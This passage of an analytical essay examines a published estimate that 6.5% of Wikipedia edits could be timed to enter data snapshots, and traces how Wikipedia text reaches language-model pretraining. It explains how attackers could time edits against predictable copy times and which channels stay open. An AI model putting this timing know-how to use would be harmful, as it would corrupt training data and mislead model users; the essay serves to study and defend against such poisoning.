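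The attacker does better by editing ten minutes earlier. With a = −40 minutes, the edit to article C goes in at 13:20, just in time, and has to last 50 minutes. The edits to A and B have to last ten minutes longer, which lowers their values only slightly. A smooth curve through the published revert figures gives about 0.34, 0.30 and 0.33 for the three articles, and the average rises to 0.32. Editing much earlier doesn't help. With a = −3 hours, all three edits are in time, but editors have at least three hours to find each one, and the average falls to about 0.21.

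Carlini and colleagues made the same comparison for all of English Wikipedia. They tried a range of adjustments, computed A(a) for each, and kept the highest value, 0.065.

### What the 6.5% measures

The paper reports that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, absent other defences. This figure is the average chance that a single edit gets into the snapshot, not the share of a fixed set of articles that an attacker could alter all at once. An attacker who edited a hundred articles once each could expect six or seven of the edits to get in, without knowing beforehand which ones, and would have to edit about 150 articles to expect ten successes. The paper's introduction claims that its attacks "guarantee" that malicious examples will appear in datasets, which is too strong because each attempt fails more than nine times in ten.

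The average may also hide large differences between articles. It would be 0.064 if edits to one article in five had a 0.32 chance of surviving and the attacker edited all the others too late. The formula also applies the same revert delays to every article. With equally good timing, a page with thousands of readers a day therefore gets the same value as a page that hardly anyone opens, though the edit to the neglected page would be more likely to survive.

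For some purposes, an attacker needs to poison only one article. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a database built from Wikipedia that is used to find politicians who were gang members. A small edit to one politician's article could put an innocent person on the list, and the error could last for months because such databases may be updated even less often than the snapshots. The 6.5% figure is only a rough guide to this attacker's chance of poisoning that particular article.

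Others have repeated the figure without its qualifications. Slides for a talk on the paper by Carlini and colleagues reduce it to "We can poison >5% of English Wikipedia". Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, describe it as at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. They multiply it by 4.3%, which they give as Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model, and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset through Wikipedia alone.

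The 0.27% estimate assumes that the attacker edits every article on English Wikipedia and replaces its entire text during one snapshot run. Adding one false sentence to a long article poisons the article but changes very few of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the pretraining data, the amount used in most of their experiments. About 2.3% of Wikipedia's text would have to be poisoned for Wikipedia alone to supply that amount. At a success rate of 6.5%, the attacker would have to overwrite more than a third of all articles, or over two million pages, in about a day. Their experiments on how poisoned data affects a model don't depend on this argument, but 0.27% is too high to be a realistic upper limit for a Wikipedia attack.

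Carlini and colleagues make a milder version of the same comparison when they call 6.5% orders of magnitude higher than earlier poisoning attacks needed. But 6.5% is a success rate per edit, while the earlier attacks' requirements were shares of the training data. The share an attacker manages to poison also depends on how many edits Wikipedia lets through.

In their study of poisoned web comments, Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs n poisoned pages must try n/p pages, where p is the probability that each attempt reaches the training data. They estimate p for a web page by multiplying three shares: 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. This gives about 0.13%, so getting ten poisoned pages through would take more than 7,000 attempts, compared with about 150 on Wikipedia.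 The real gap is probably smaller, because the 0.13% accounts for model builders' filtering and the 6.5% for Wikipedia does not.

### Why the true rate could be lower or higher

According to Carlini and colleagues, limits on how fast one person may edit and blocks on the attacker's IP addresses would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5% of articles. Both matter more as the attack grows. The estimate also treats edits as independent, but patrollers who find one bad edit often check the same user's other changes, as they did in Magnus's test. A large campaign would therefore have a lower success rate per edit than a single vandal.

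Carlini and colleagues also admit that they "cheat" by choosing the value of the adjustment, a, that worked best for the snapshot they were studying, while a real attacker would have to choose it before the run. They don't consider this a major limitation, because an attacker could learn a good value from earlier runs. That is plausible if runs speed up by a similar amount each time, since a single value fitted to millions of articles is unlikely to reflect chance patterns. But they don't report testing a value chosen from one run on the next.

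Other choices make the estimate too low, including the strict bounds on copy times and revert delays that are probably too short. The formula also counts only one attempt per article. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker determined to alter a particular article could try again after a revert, which would raise the chance of altering it.

The 6.5% also seems too low given the paper's own numbers. About 10% of reverts took more than a day. An attacker who set a to −24 hours would edit every article a full day before its predicted copy time. Nearly all the edits would be in time, because the predictions were mostly right to within half an hour and the intervals around the copy times averaged less than an hour wide. Nearly a tenth of the edits would still be live when the worker arrived, so A(a) would be just under 0.10, and the maximum over all adjustments must be at least that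 high. An adjustment of a few hours would do better, giving around 0.2 if the revert data follow a smooth curve between an hour and a day.

Carlini and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have tried only a narrow range of adjustments, or their calculation may have included a correction that they do not describe. The 6.5% looks like a cautious figure for an isolated edit that nobody blocks, and the published inputs would support a rate two or three times as high. The check also shows that much of the danger comes from slow reverts, since an edit that stays up for more than a day can get into a snapshot even if the attacker knows little more than the date of the run.

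### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 of the 39 non-English Wikipedias in Wiki-40B, a text dataset that researchers often use to train multilingual models. The estimated rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers stress, as they did for English, that rate limits and blocks would make such high rates very unlikely in practice.

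The researchers give two reasons why small wikis are often easier targets. A snapshot of a small wiki takes less time to make, so predictions of when an article will be copied can't be as far off. If the whole run lasts twenty minutes, someone who knows only when it starts can't be off by more than twenty minutes for any article. Small wikis also change less between snapshots, so the workers' pace is steadier and earlier copy times predict the next ones better.

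Larger wikis should then resemble the English one, and Carlini and colleagues suggest this may be why the Spanish, Danish and Italian rates are comparable to the English rate. But Danish Wikipedia is far smaller than the other two, so size is not the whole explanation. Some of the spread may come from differences in how well the search for revert comments worked in each language.

The method gives rates that are too low for some of the smallest wikis. It uses edits to bound copy times, so the bounds are far apart on wikis where people rarely edit. Suppose a worker copies an article at noon on both a busy wiki and a quiet one, and the attacker predicts both times correctly. Nearby edits might place the copy between 11:50 and 12:10 on the busy wiki, but only between 9:00 and 15:00 on the quiet one. To count in full, an edit must last twenty minutes on the busy wiki but six hours on the quiet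 one. With English Wikipedia's revert delays, the calculated survival chance is about 0.38 on the busy wiki and about 0.17 on the quiet one, although the attacker's real chance is the same on both. Carlini and colleagues name Slovak and Slovenian as wikis with very small lower bounds for this reason. A low rate may therefore mean that a wiki is hard to poison or just that it has few edits to measure with.

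The multilingual rates are also based on less complete revert data than the English rate, because the researchers could recognise only some of the reverts in each language. Patrolling may have changed since 2022. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) describes how, in 2023, researchers fine-tuned language models in 47 languages to predict whether editors will revert an edit. Patrollers who use such predictions to check the most suspicious edits first could find bad ones sooner, which would lower the rates, most of all on wikis without an anti-vandalism bot.

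### A study without edits

Carlini and colleagues calculated all these rates from past records because they thought it unethical to plant bad edits that volunteers would have to clean up. They accept that this made the analysis less accurate.

Another reason for restraint is that a successful experiment would leave a false sentence in a published snapshot for good, even if the researcher removed it from the article an hour later, and strangers may train models on it. Wikipedia's page about research on the site welcomes scholars and says that much valuable work depends on volunteers who agree to take part, but it also points them to a policy called NOTLAB, short for "not a laboratory". Like Carlini and colleagues, Graf and colleagues left live sites alone. They inserted their planted comments into stored copies of web pages.

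However, nobody has observed the whole sequence. The study gives evidence that copy times are predictable and that many reverts are slow, and the formula combines the two. This combination can't show how patrollers would respond to somebody deliberately targeting a snapshot, or whether deceptive edits would last as long as the edits in the records.

The researchers tested split-view poisoning more fully than Wikipedia poisoning, for which they tried neither a malicious edit nor its effect on a model. They bought six expired domains for each image dataset they studied and logged requests to them for twelve months, starting in August 2022. They answered image requests with an error message and offered to return any domain that its former owner had let lapse by accident. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M with poisoned ones and trained an image model on it. The model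 gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases.

A closer test was possible using past vandalism, without any new edits. Researchers could take every reverted edit from the hour before an article's predicted copy time, check whether the snapshot contains it, and compare the share found with what the formula gives for edits made at those times. This would test the predicted copy times and the revert delays together. Carlini and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

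Peer review did not settle these questions. The conference version of the paper includes the reviewers' concerns, one of which touches on edits. In their reply, Carlini and colleagues discuss only the hashes that protect against split-view poisoning and neither defend nor revise the Wikipedia estimate.

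## The copies of Wikipedia that model builders use, and how predictable each one is

The 6.5% estimate describes the snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation made in 2022. The Foundation has since cut its schedule to one run a month and built a second, quite different snapshot system. Model builders can also get Wikipedia's text from the Foundation's commercial service, other people's cleaned datasets, or web crawls. To time an edit, an attacker has to know when somebody will copy the article, which is much easier to find out for some of these sources than for others.

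### The older XML dumps

Most people who train on Wikipedia probably start from pages-articles, a file produced by the older snapshot system. Wikipedia's download page recommends this file, which includes the current revisions of articles, templates and image descriptions. The small library described in corpus-wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia* also reads it, in parts, so that it can parse the first ones while the rest are still downloading. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* (2026), most creators of training corpora download a wikitext snapshot, parse it with their own script and flatten the result into plain text. Enterprise sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making this method sound crude, but the description is plausible. The largest AI companies rarely say which file they use.

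Until the end of 2025 the older system ran twice a month. The second run left out old revisions, so engineers called it partial, but it was as useful for training as the first. On 12 January 2026 the Foundation decided to drop it, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The run due on 20 January never started, and users found out about the change by asking where it was. One wrote that the change had broken his workflows, and an engineer agreed that the Foundation should have announced it first.

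At the same time the Foundation deprecated the older XML files with full histories and the one with current revisions of every kind of page, meaning that people should stop relying on them. Its download page applies the label too broadly, to all the older XML files. When a user pointed out that the newer system had no equivalent of pages-articles, the file that model builders are most likely to use, an engineer replied in the same task that there was no plan to remove it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* (2026), staff told a bot operator that the database tables published next to the text will also continue, once a month.

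Reducing the number of snapshots from 24 a year to 12 is no defence against these attacks, although the longer gap between runs may make predictions slightly worse. Suppose somebody builds a popular dataset from one of the year's snapshots, picked at random. With 24 snapshots, an attacker who timed one edit for one of them had a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the right one. Multiplied by 6.5%, that is about 1 in 370. With 12 snapshots, it is about 1 in 185. An attacker who tried every run would have half as many attempts but the same overall chance as before.

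It is less clear how predictable copy times still are. Engineers have moved the older system to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a pool of servers, and a scheduler called Airflow now starts the jobs, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. Workers may still read articles in order of ID, but their pace in 2022 can't be used to predict their pace on other machines. Editors still need time to find bad edits, and the published file still doesn't change, so predictability is the only one of the attack's three conditions in doubt. Carlini and colleagues worked from public records, so anyone could repeat their analysis on recent snapshots, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

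### The new exports

The newer system, MediaWiki Content File Exports, works from records of edits instead of reading articles from the live wiki. When somebody edits a page, the wiki software sends out an event, a short record of the change, and another program adds the page's text to it. A regular job then merges the events into a table in the Foundation's data lake, its store for large-scale analysis. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider renaming columns and/or table to abide by the data modeling guidelines* describes this table as holding every revision of every page on every wiki, with daily updates. Engineers had hoped to update it every hour but gave up in October 2024 because the merge kept taking longer than an hour (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Run Dumps 2.0 main DAG at a daily cadence rather than hourly*, 2024).

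A second table, also updated daily, holds only the current revision of each page. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, one of its uses is to supply data for the exports. Separate jobs write each table to XML files once a month.

In a full run of the history export, the job for English Wikipedia took a little over 26 hours, about as long as an English snapshot took in 2022. A worker in the older system reads the live wiki as people edit it, but the export job reads a table. The table is in a format called Iceberg, which lets a query work from one version of the data even if another job is updating it. One export therefore probably captures all the English articles as they were at a single moment, however long the job takes.

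The engineering tasks don't specify that moment. In the same run, the jobs for the 26 largest wikis ran one at a time and took nearly six days in total. If each job uses the newest version of the table when it starts, wikis later in the queue get more recent text. If the exports instead leave out revisions made after a fixed date, all wikis have the same cutoff.

The choice of rule determines whether the export includes late reverts. Suppose a vandal changes an article on the evening before the fixed date, a volunteer reverts the change the next morning, and the export job starts two days later. The Foundation's table already contains the revert when the job starts. The export has the correct text under the first rule but the vandal's text under the second.

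### One cut-off for every article

Giving all articles the same cut-off T makes a snapshot more consistent, but it also makes the copy time easier to know. Every t_i equals T, so an outsider who knows T doesn't have to reconstruct the sawtooth from fitted lines and avoids the error in those lines. That helps an attacker who cares about one article, because an edit made closer to the copy time is more likely to survive. By the revert figures for 2021 and 2022, a bad edit survives in about 32% of cases if it is made an hour early and in about half if it is made five minutes early.

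A shared cut-off is worse for an attacker trying to alter thousands of articles. An account that made one bad edit a minute for a day, without being blocked, would make 1,440 edits. If articles were copied one after another over that day, each edit could be made an hour before its article was copied, and about 460 would get in. With a single cut-off at the end of the day, the early edits would have to last for most of it, and about 220 would survive, based on a smooth curve through the same revert figures. In practice, patrollers would block such an account long before the day ended, and with a single cut-off they would also know when to watch most closely.

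Engineers built the new system for reliability, and the published tasks contain no sign that they considered poisoning when they chose its timing. The Foundation could still change whether the copy times are public and whether they are the same for every article.

### Reverts that go missing

The new system can also miss a revert made days before the cut-off. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, which sets out a design from 2024, acknowledges that the event system may miss events. It says the older dumps are no better, because they frequently skip rows when errors occur. If a volunteer reverts vandalism but the event for the revert is lost, the live article is correct while the table still lists the vandal's version as current. An export made at that point would contain the bad text.

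The engineers' remedy is to compare the table with a copy of the wiki's own database, list the revisions that are missing or don't match, and fetch them again. They planned a daily check of the previous day's edits, leaving out roughly the last hour because those events might not have arrived yet, and a monthly check of each wiki's entire history. These checks would normally restore a lost revert within a day or two, but the export could run before then.

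The list of mismatches held 826,721,216 entries in January 2025, a year before the Foundation released the exports. An entry may record only a wrong detail, such as a page title, rather than a lost text, and the engineers were still filling the table. Later, Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* still listed the accuracy of these checks among the table's open problems, along with duplicate rows for the same revision. An attacker can't choose which reverts will go missing, so the fault would let in a few bad edits at random and wouldn't help with timing.

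Model builders have little reason to switch to the exports yet. The exports come in many pieces with no combined version, and there is no articles-only edition, so builders have to filter out talk and user pages. One user whose programs read pages-articles wrote that converting them to the full exports was possible but would make them slower. Builders who switch still get a fixed file with a public date. Each wiki's export goes into a dated folder, and a list of file hashes appears there only when the export has succeeded.

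### Wikimedia Enterprise and ready-made datasets

Wikimedia Enterprise offers the same articles through its Snapshot API, which lets a customer's program download whole wikis on a schedule the customer controls. A free account can request a new copy every month. Another interface returns the latest revision of a single article, but free accounts are limited to 50,000 requests a month, so copying all of English Wikipedia that way would take more than twelve years.

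An outsider doesn't see when a particular company downloads its copy. Even so, Wikimedia Enterprise may produce the files behind the Snapshot API at regular times, and someone who learned those times could treat them as copy times, without knowing which customers would train on the files. Less is public now than before. An older page on Enterprise's HTML copies describes free downloads with a dated folder for each run, but the Foundation now directs people to the Snapshot API for new copies and keeps the remaining public ones in an archive.

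Enterprise also attaches machine-learning scores to each revision, one of which estimates the risk that editors will revert it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that such information helps customers decide whether to keep their current text or replace it with the new version. A builder who maintains a running copy could keep the previous revision whenever a new one has a high score, which would block a bad edit that the score catches, however well the attacker timed it. But models that predict reverts learn from past reverts, so they should do well on obscenities and blanked pages, and worse on a plausible false date of the kind that editors often miss.

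Builders can instead use an already cleaned dataset. Enterprise publishes one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. It covers English and French Wikipedia, with one row for each of 10,468,881 articles. Unlike most cleaned copies, it records which revision each text came from. The current edition dates from May 2026, and Enterprise publishes new ones whenever it chooses. Enterprise also released a dataset on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in April 2025 (Wikimedia Enterprise, *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot*, 2025) and updated it in May 2026.

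Without a public timetable, an outsider can't time an edit to land in the next edition. An attacker would have to rely on edits that last for weeks or months, which would get into most snapshots anyway. An irregular schedule also means that mistakes stay longer. Any bad text in the April 2025 Kaggle dataset had about thirteen months before an update could remove it.

### Web crawls

Carlini and colleagues looked at snapshots because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. Common Crawl, a non-profit, still includes Wikipedia pages in the crawls of billions of web pages it publishes roughly every month. Many pretraining corpora start from these crawls, so a builder who never uses a Wikipedia snapshot may still train on some of Wikipedia.

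The rough schedule of these crawls is public, but not the time when the crawler will visit a given page. If it reads an article once, at a random time in a two-week crawl, it has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of capturing a bad edit that stays up for nine minutes, and a 1 in 14 chance of capturing one that lasts a full day. The crawler may also skip some articles in any given crawl. Crawling Wikipedia pages therefore does not meet the attack's first condition, though it still meets the other two.

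The 2023 version of Carlini and colleagues' paper describes Common Crawl as open to an attack that resembles both frontrunning and split-view poisoning. Someone who buys an expired domain that the crawler has visited before can wait for the crawler to return and, unlike on Wikipedia, no volunteers will revert the content in the meantime.

AI companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the Foundation has complained about the load that bots collecting material for AI put on its servers. A company's crawler visits pages on a private schedule. The Foundation can see these visits in its server logs, but Wikipedia's editors can't. If the company keeps only its latest copy of each page, a later visit would also replace bad text with the corrected version, so neither the first condition nor the third would hold. A company that keeps every copy would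 keep the bad one too.

A crawler may also find old revisions of Wikipedia articles on the many sites that republish them. Some of these sites are slow to update, just as search engines kept showing the Black Tom vandalism for days after an editor removed it. A crawl that reached an outdated copy would pick up text that was no longer on Wikipedia.

This weakens the 2023 paper's assumption that Wikipedia reaches models through its snapshots, but it doesn't make the snapshots safe. A builder who combines a snapshot with a web crawl may have several versions of the same article from different dates. The model then trains on other versions besides the poisoned one, unless the builder removes near-duplicates and happens to keep the poisoned version. An outsider would rarely know the rules that determine which version the builder keeps.

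### How an old snapshot stays in use

The Foundation deletes its snapshots after about six months, according to the notes to *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, a deposit in the Dryad research archive. The deposit contains edit records for seven language editions so that others can reproduce research based on those records.

Datasets made from a snapshot have no such expiry date. Somebody downloads the snapshot, strips the markup and publishes the result, and others use it to save themselves the work. Some mix it into larger collections, which others download. One widely used cleaned copy of Wikipedia on Hugging Face went more than eighteen months without an update. A dataset made from a mid-2024 snapshot would still contain the article on Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed, although editors have long since dealt with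 the article.

Cleaning makes such errors harder to trace. Enterprise notes that the usual conversion to plain text discards who made the latest revision and when. Without the revision's number or time stamp, someone who finds a suspicious sentence in the dataset can't directly look up whether it came from an edit that lasted four minutes or one that stood for years. By then, the Foundation may also have deleted the snapshot needed to check.

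Nobody can recall a bad snapshot. Engineers designing the download site for the new exports considered whether it could later require a login, which would have let the Foundation write to everyone who had downloaded a particular file, but they dropped the idea. The site limits each address to three connections and requires download programs to identify themselves, but these rules exist to share capacity. Even a complete list of downloaders would leave out people who got the text from someone else's dataset.

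An attacker can't control which snapshot will be reused for years. Datasets become popular for reasons unrelated to the month of their source, such as good cleaning or early inclusion in a well-known corpus. The attacker can only time an edit for one snapshot and hope that somebody builds on it. If that happens, bad text that was live on Wikipedia for ten minutes can go into new models for years.

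## How much weight Wikipedia gets in pretraining

A bad edit in a snapshot can affect a model only if the model is trained on that article, and developers differ widely in how many times they train on each article. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three passes through English Wikipedia. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, left out about a third of the articles and trained on roughly one pass through the rest.

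### Three measures and the repetition factor

People who write about poisoning measure Wikipedia's share of training data in different ways, and their figures for the same model can differ severalfold.

The share of documents ignores length, so an encyclopedia article counts as much as a novel. In MassiveText, a corpus that DeepMind built in 2021, the average book has about 167,000 tokens and the average English Wikipedia article about 630, based on the counts in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). The share of tokens accounts for length by measuring the fraction of all the collected text that comes from Wikipedia.

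Wikipedia's mixture weight is the fraction of tokens seen in pretraining that come from Wikipedia, and the model's builder chooses it. If the builder goes through the whole collection exactly once, the weight equals Wikipedia's share of the collection's tokens. Many builders instead upweight some sources, meaning they draw on them more often than their size would suggest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists five sources with about 499 billion tokens in total. Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens are 0.6% of that, but OpenAI gave it a mixture weight of 3%.

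With the weight, one can work out the repetition factor, the average number of times the model sees each document of a source:

repetition factor = (mixture weight × training tokens) / (tokens in the source).

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so for Wikipedia the factor is

(0.03 × 300 billion) / 3 billion = 3.

OpenAI's figure is 3.4. Rounding could explain the gap, because the published weights are whole percentages that add up to 101%. But it can't explain the gap for WebText2, a collection of web pages, where the formula gives 3.5 and OpenAI gives 2.9. The published repetition factors therefore seem to be approximate.

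For an attacker who gets one bad edit into a snapshot, the repetition factor matters more than the weight because it gives the number of times the model will train on that article. When the factor is below 1, the model trains on some articles once and never on others. The weight would matter more to someone who controlled all of Wikipedia, since it sets the share of training that person could influence.

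### Mixtures from 2018 to 2023

Wikipedia's reputation as a major source of training data for language models comes largely from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words in BERT's training set. *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020) gives consistent counts of 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 800 million from a collection of books. Wikipedia's share was large because of its size relative to the books, which were BERT's only other source.

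By 2020 there was so much more web text than Wikipedia text that sampling each in proportion to its size would have reduced Wikipedia to a fraction of a percent of the training data. OpenAI instead used less than half of its Common Crawl text and repeated the sources it thought better, because its researchers had found that Common Crawl, even lightly filtered, tended to be of lower quality than curated datasets. Repetition encourages overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular texts instead of learning general patterns, and the researchers accepted a small amount of it to get better data. Repeating Wikipedia therefore makes a model more likely to memorize its articles, including their mistakes.

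According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind tried seven combinations of weights for the web pages, books and news in Gopher's training data, but fixed Wikipedia at 2% so that the model would go through all of it at least once.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) followed OpenAI's example in an open corpus of 22 sources. It describes Wikipedia as clean English expository prose that covers many fields, and the corpus includes it three times. The English text takes up 6.38 GiB, about 0.8% of the Pile before any repetition. Tripling it raised its share only to 1.53% (measured in bytes, not tokens), because most of the other sources were repeated too, about 1.5 times on average. The builders of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia all trained on the Pile and so adopted the same weighting. Two passes through the whole corpus train a model on each Wikipedia article six times.

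Meta gave Wikipedia a higher weight in its first LLaMA models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of training tokens, drawn from 83 GB of text in 20 languages. The two larger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and went through each article 2.45 times on average. The two smaller ones trained on 1 trillion tokens in the same proportions, which works out to 1.75 times.

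The Wikipedia snapshots in LLaMA's training data date from June to August 2022, close to the 1 June snapshot from which Carlini and colleagues plotted the sawtooth. Meta's paper doesn't give the exact dates, but if a bad edit was in a snapshot Meta used, the larger models were probably trained on it two or three times.

Carlini and colleagues cite BERT and the Pile as evidence that many language datasets rely heavily on English Wikipedia. BERT supports this, but Wikipedia makes up only 1.5% of the Pile, even with its text included three times.

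### Open mixtures since 2024

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can track Wikipedia's share from one generation to the next. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the first corpus, in which Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 4.3 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, or 0.14%.

This figure of 0.14% is far below the 4.3% that Zhang and colleagues gave for Wikipedia's share of OLMo's pretraining data. They may have misread the 4.3 billion tokens as a percentage. Their number could be right only if the institute had repeated Wikipedia about thirty times as often as the average text. With a share of 0.14%, their upper limit on what an attacker could poison through Wikipedia falls from 0.27% of the dataset to about 0.009%. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset, as in most of their experiments, would take about 70%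 of the text of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, not the 2.3% their figure implies.

The share fell again in the next generation's corpus, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of its roughly 3.9 trillion tokens, or 0.1%. This text takes up 16.2 GB in both corpora, but the token counts differ because the researchers used different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens.

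For Olmo 3, the institute collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports separate counts for the pool and the mix, which are easy to confuse. Wikipedia and Wikibooks have 6.67 million documents in the pool, or 0.067% of its documents, the figure that Graf and colleagues quote for Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. In the mix, the two sources make up 0.11% of the documents but only 0.04% of the tokens. The mix contains 2.51 billion of the pool's 3.69 billion Wikipedia and Wikibooks tokens, so the repetition factor is about 0.68.

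Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents contributed anything to the mix. If the 6.5% success rate for getting a bad edit into a snapshot applied to this copy of Wikipedia, a bad edit would have about a 4% chance of reaching the model in pretraining.

The copy came from Dolma, and its text stops in March 2023. A bad edit in it would have stayed in the institute's data through all three generations of models, the last of which came out more than two years later.

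The Olmo team arrived at this low weight by training many tiny models on different mixtures, measuring how well each did on a set of tasks, and using the results to predict the best weights. They also avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because further repetition brings rapidly diminishing returns. Maths pages appear about 4.5 times in the mix, program code three times, and scientific papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language, more than twice. Builders still upweight the sources they value, but the Olmo team kept Wikipedia at roughly its natural share.

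Wikipedia could hardly have kept its old weight in Olmo's corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. English Wikipedia has grown slowly, from 3 billion tokens in GPT-3's data to about 3.7 billion in Olmo's, even with Wikibooks and the Simple English edition included. To match GPT-3's 3% weight, the Olmo team would have had to repeat it about 48 times. Seven repetitions would have brought it to only 0.44%.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models with between 0.6 and 2.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Wikipedia makes up 6% of their 60-billion-token training mixture, the highest weight in the table below. But the largest model trained on only 50 billion tokens, which included about five sixths of the Wikipedia text once, and the smallest trained on 12 billion, which included about a fifth.

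| Model or corpus | Wikipedia text | Length of training | Mixture weight | Times the model sees each article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2021) | 6.38 GiB | 1,254 GiB, one pass over the corpus | 1.53% | 3 |
| LLaMA, two larger models (2023) | 83 GB in 20 languages | 1.4 trillion tokens | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters (2025) | 3.69 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.04% | 0.68 |
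| Research model, 2.5 billion parameters (2026) | 3.62 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 6% | 0.8 |

### Smaller languages

Wikipedia can count for more in languages with less text. The 2021 MassiveText table weights each language separately and lists Wikipedias in nine languages other than English. In each of the nine, the weights make one token in twelve come from Wikipedia. The Swahili Wikipedia had only 15 million tokens, less than 1% of the Swahili text in the corpus, so DeepMind had to repeat it often to reach that proportion.

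With these weights, a run of 300 billion tokens would include each Swahili article about eight times, each English article about twice, and fewer than half of the German articles. Carlini and colleagues estimated that many smaller Wikipedias are easier to poison than the English one. A bad edit to one of these editions is more likely to get into the snapshot, and if the builder repeats that edition, the model will train on the edit more often.

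These weights are five years old, and multilingual corpora have grown since. But developers still have reason to repeat good text in any language where it is scarce.

### What undisclosed mixtures might contain

Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the pretraining data mixtures of their current models. Soldaini and colleagues found that the documentation for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude contained little or no information about the training data, not even its size.

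Developers who release a model's weights often don't disclose the mixture either. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only broad categories, with about half the data for general knowledge, a quarter for maths and reasoning, 17% for code and 8% for other languages. Wikipedia could be a large or a tiny part of the general knowledge half. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against fixed criteria. Only three met the criterion for reporting what kinds of sources the data came from, and none of the three was among the 27 that release weights without the data and code needed to reproduce the model. The criteria are strict, so a release that failed may still have reported something useful. But Meta's later reports don't break the data down by named source, as Touvron and colleagues did for the first LLaMA.

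Tokenizers reveal a little about the mix of data used to train a model. A common way to build one is to repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces of text, so the order of the merges reflects how often each pair occurred in the tokenizer's training text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that 62.6% of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Those estimates can't replace published weights because they describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining data. For example, OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, although it trained GPT-3 on a very different mixture.

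Wikipedia's size also limits its weight, though less tightly. A closed developer who trains on about six trillion tokens, as the Olmo team did, would have to repeat English Wikipedia dozens of times to give it several percent of the training mix, and published work gives little reason to do that. Including other languages reduces the repetition needed. LLaMA's weight and repetition factor imply that its 20 Wikipedia editions held about 26 billion tokens. Seven passes over that much text would be about 3% of a six-trillion-token run.

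Developers heavily upweighted Wikipedia in the years of GPT-3, the Pile and LLaMA, and some probably still do in small research runs and in languages with little text. The Olmo team no longer upweights it in pretraining. Nobody outside the companies knows the weight used for the largest commercial models, though several percent for English Wikipedia alone looks unlikely. A bad edit could do harm even at a low weight, since the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data.

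### Filters that prefer Wikipedia's style

The mixture weight covers only text taken directly from Wikipedia. Wikipedia also influences which other web pages are included, because several builders have used it as an example of good writing when filtering them.

To replicate a smaller GPT-3 model, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) combined 12 GB of English Wikipedia with about 24 times as much web text (292 GB) that had passed a filter for resemblance to Wikipedia's style. The filter came from CCNet, a set of programs for cleaning Common Crawl that Soldaini and colleagues also used for Dolma. CCNet scores a page by how well a simple language model predicts its words, and treats pages that resemble Wikipedia as better. By that measure, about 22% of Dolma's web pages were high quality and half were low quality.

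Touvron and colleagues went further by training a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from randomly chosen pages, then keeping only the web pages it classified as cited.

A quality filter trained on Wikipedia does not pass on particular false claims. It learns what encyclopedic prose looks like from many pages, so one bad edit would hardly change it. But a page that republishes a vandalised article is still written like Wikipedia, so the filter will tend to keep it. Not all filters still select for Wikipedia's style. The Olmo 3 team trained its quality classifier on explanations from Reddit and conversations with chatbots, and did not use Wikipedia as an example of good text.

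### Copies and deduplication

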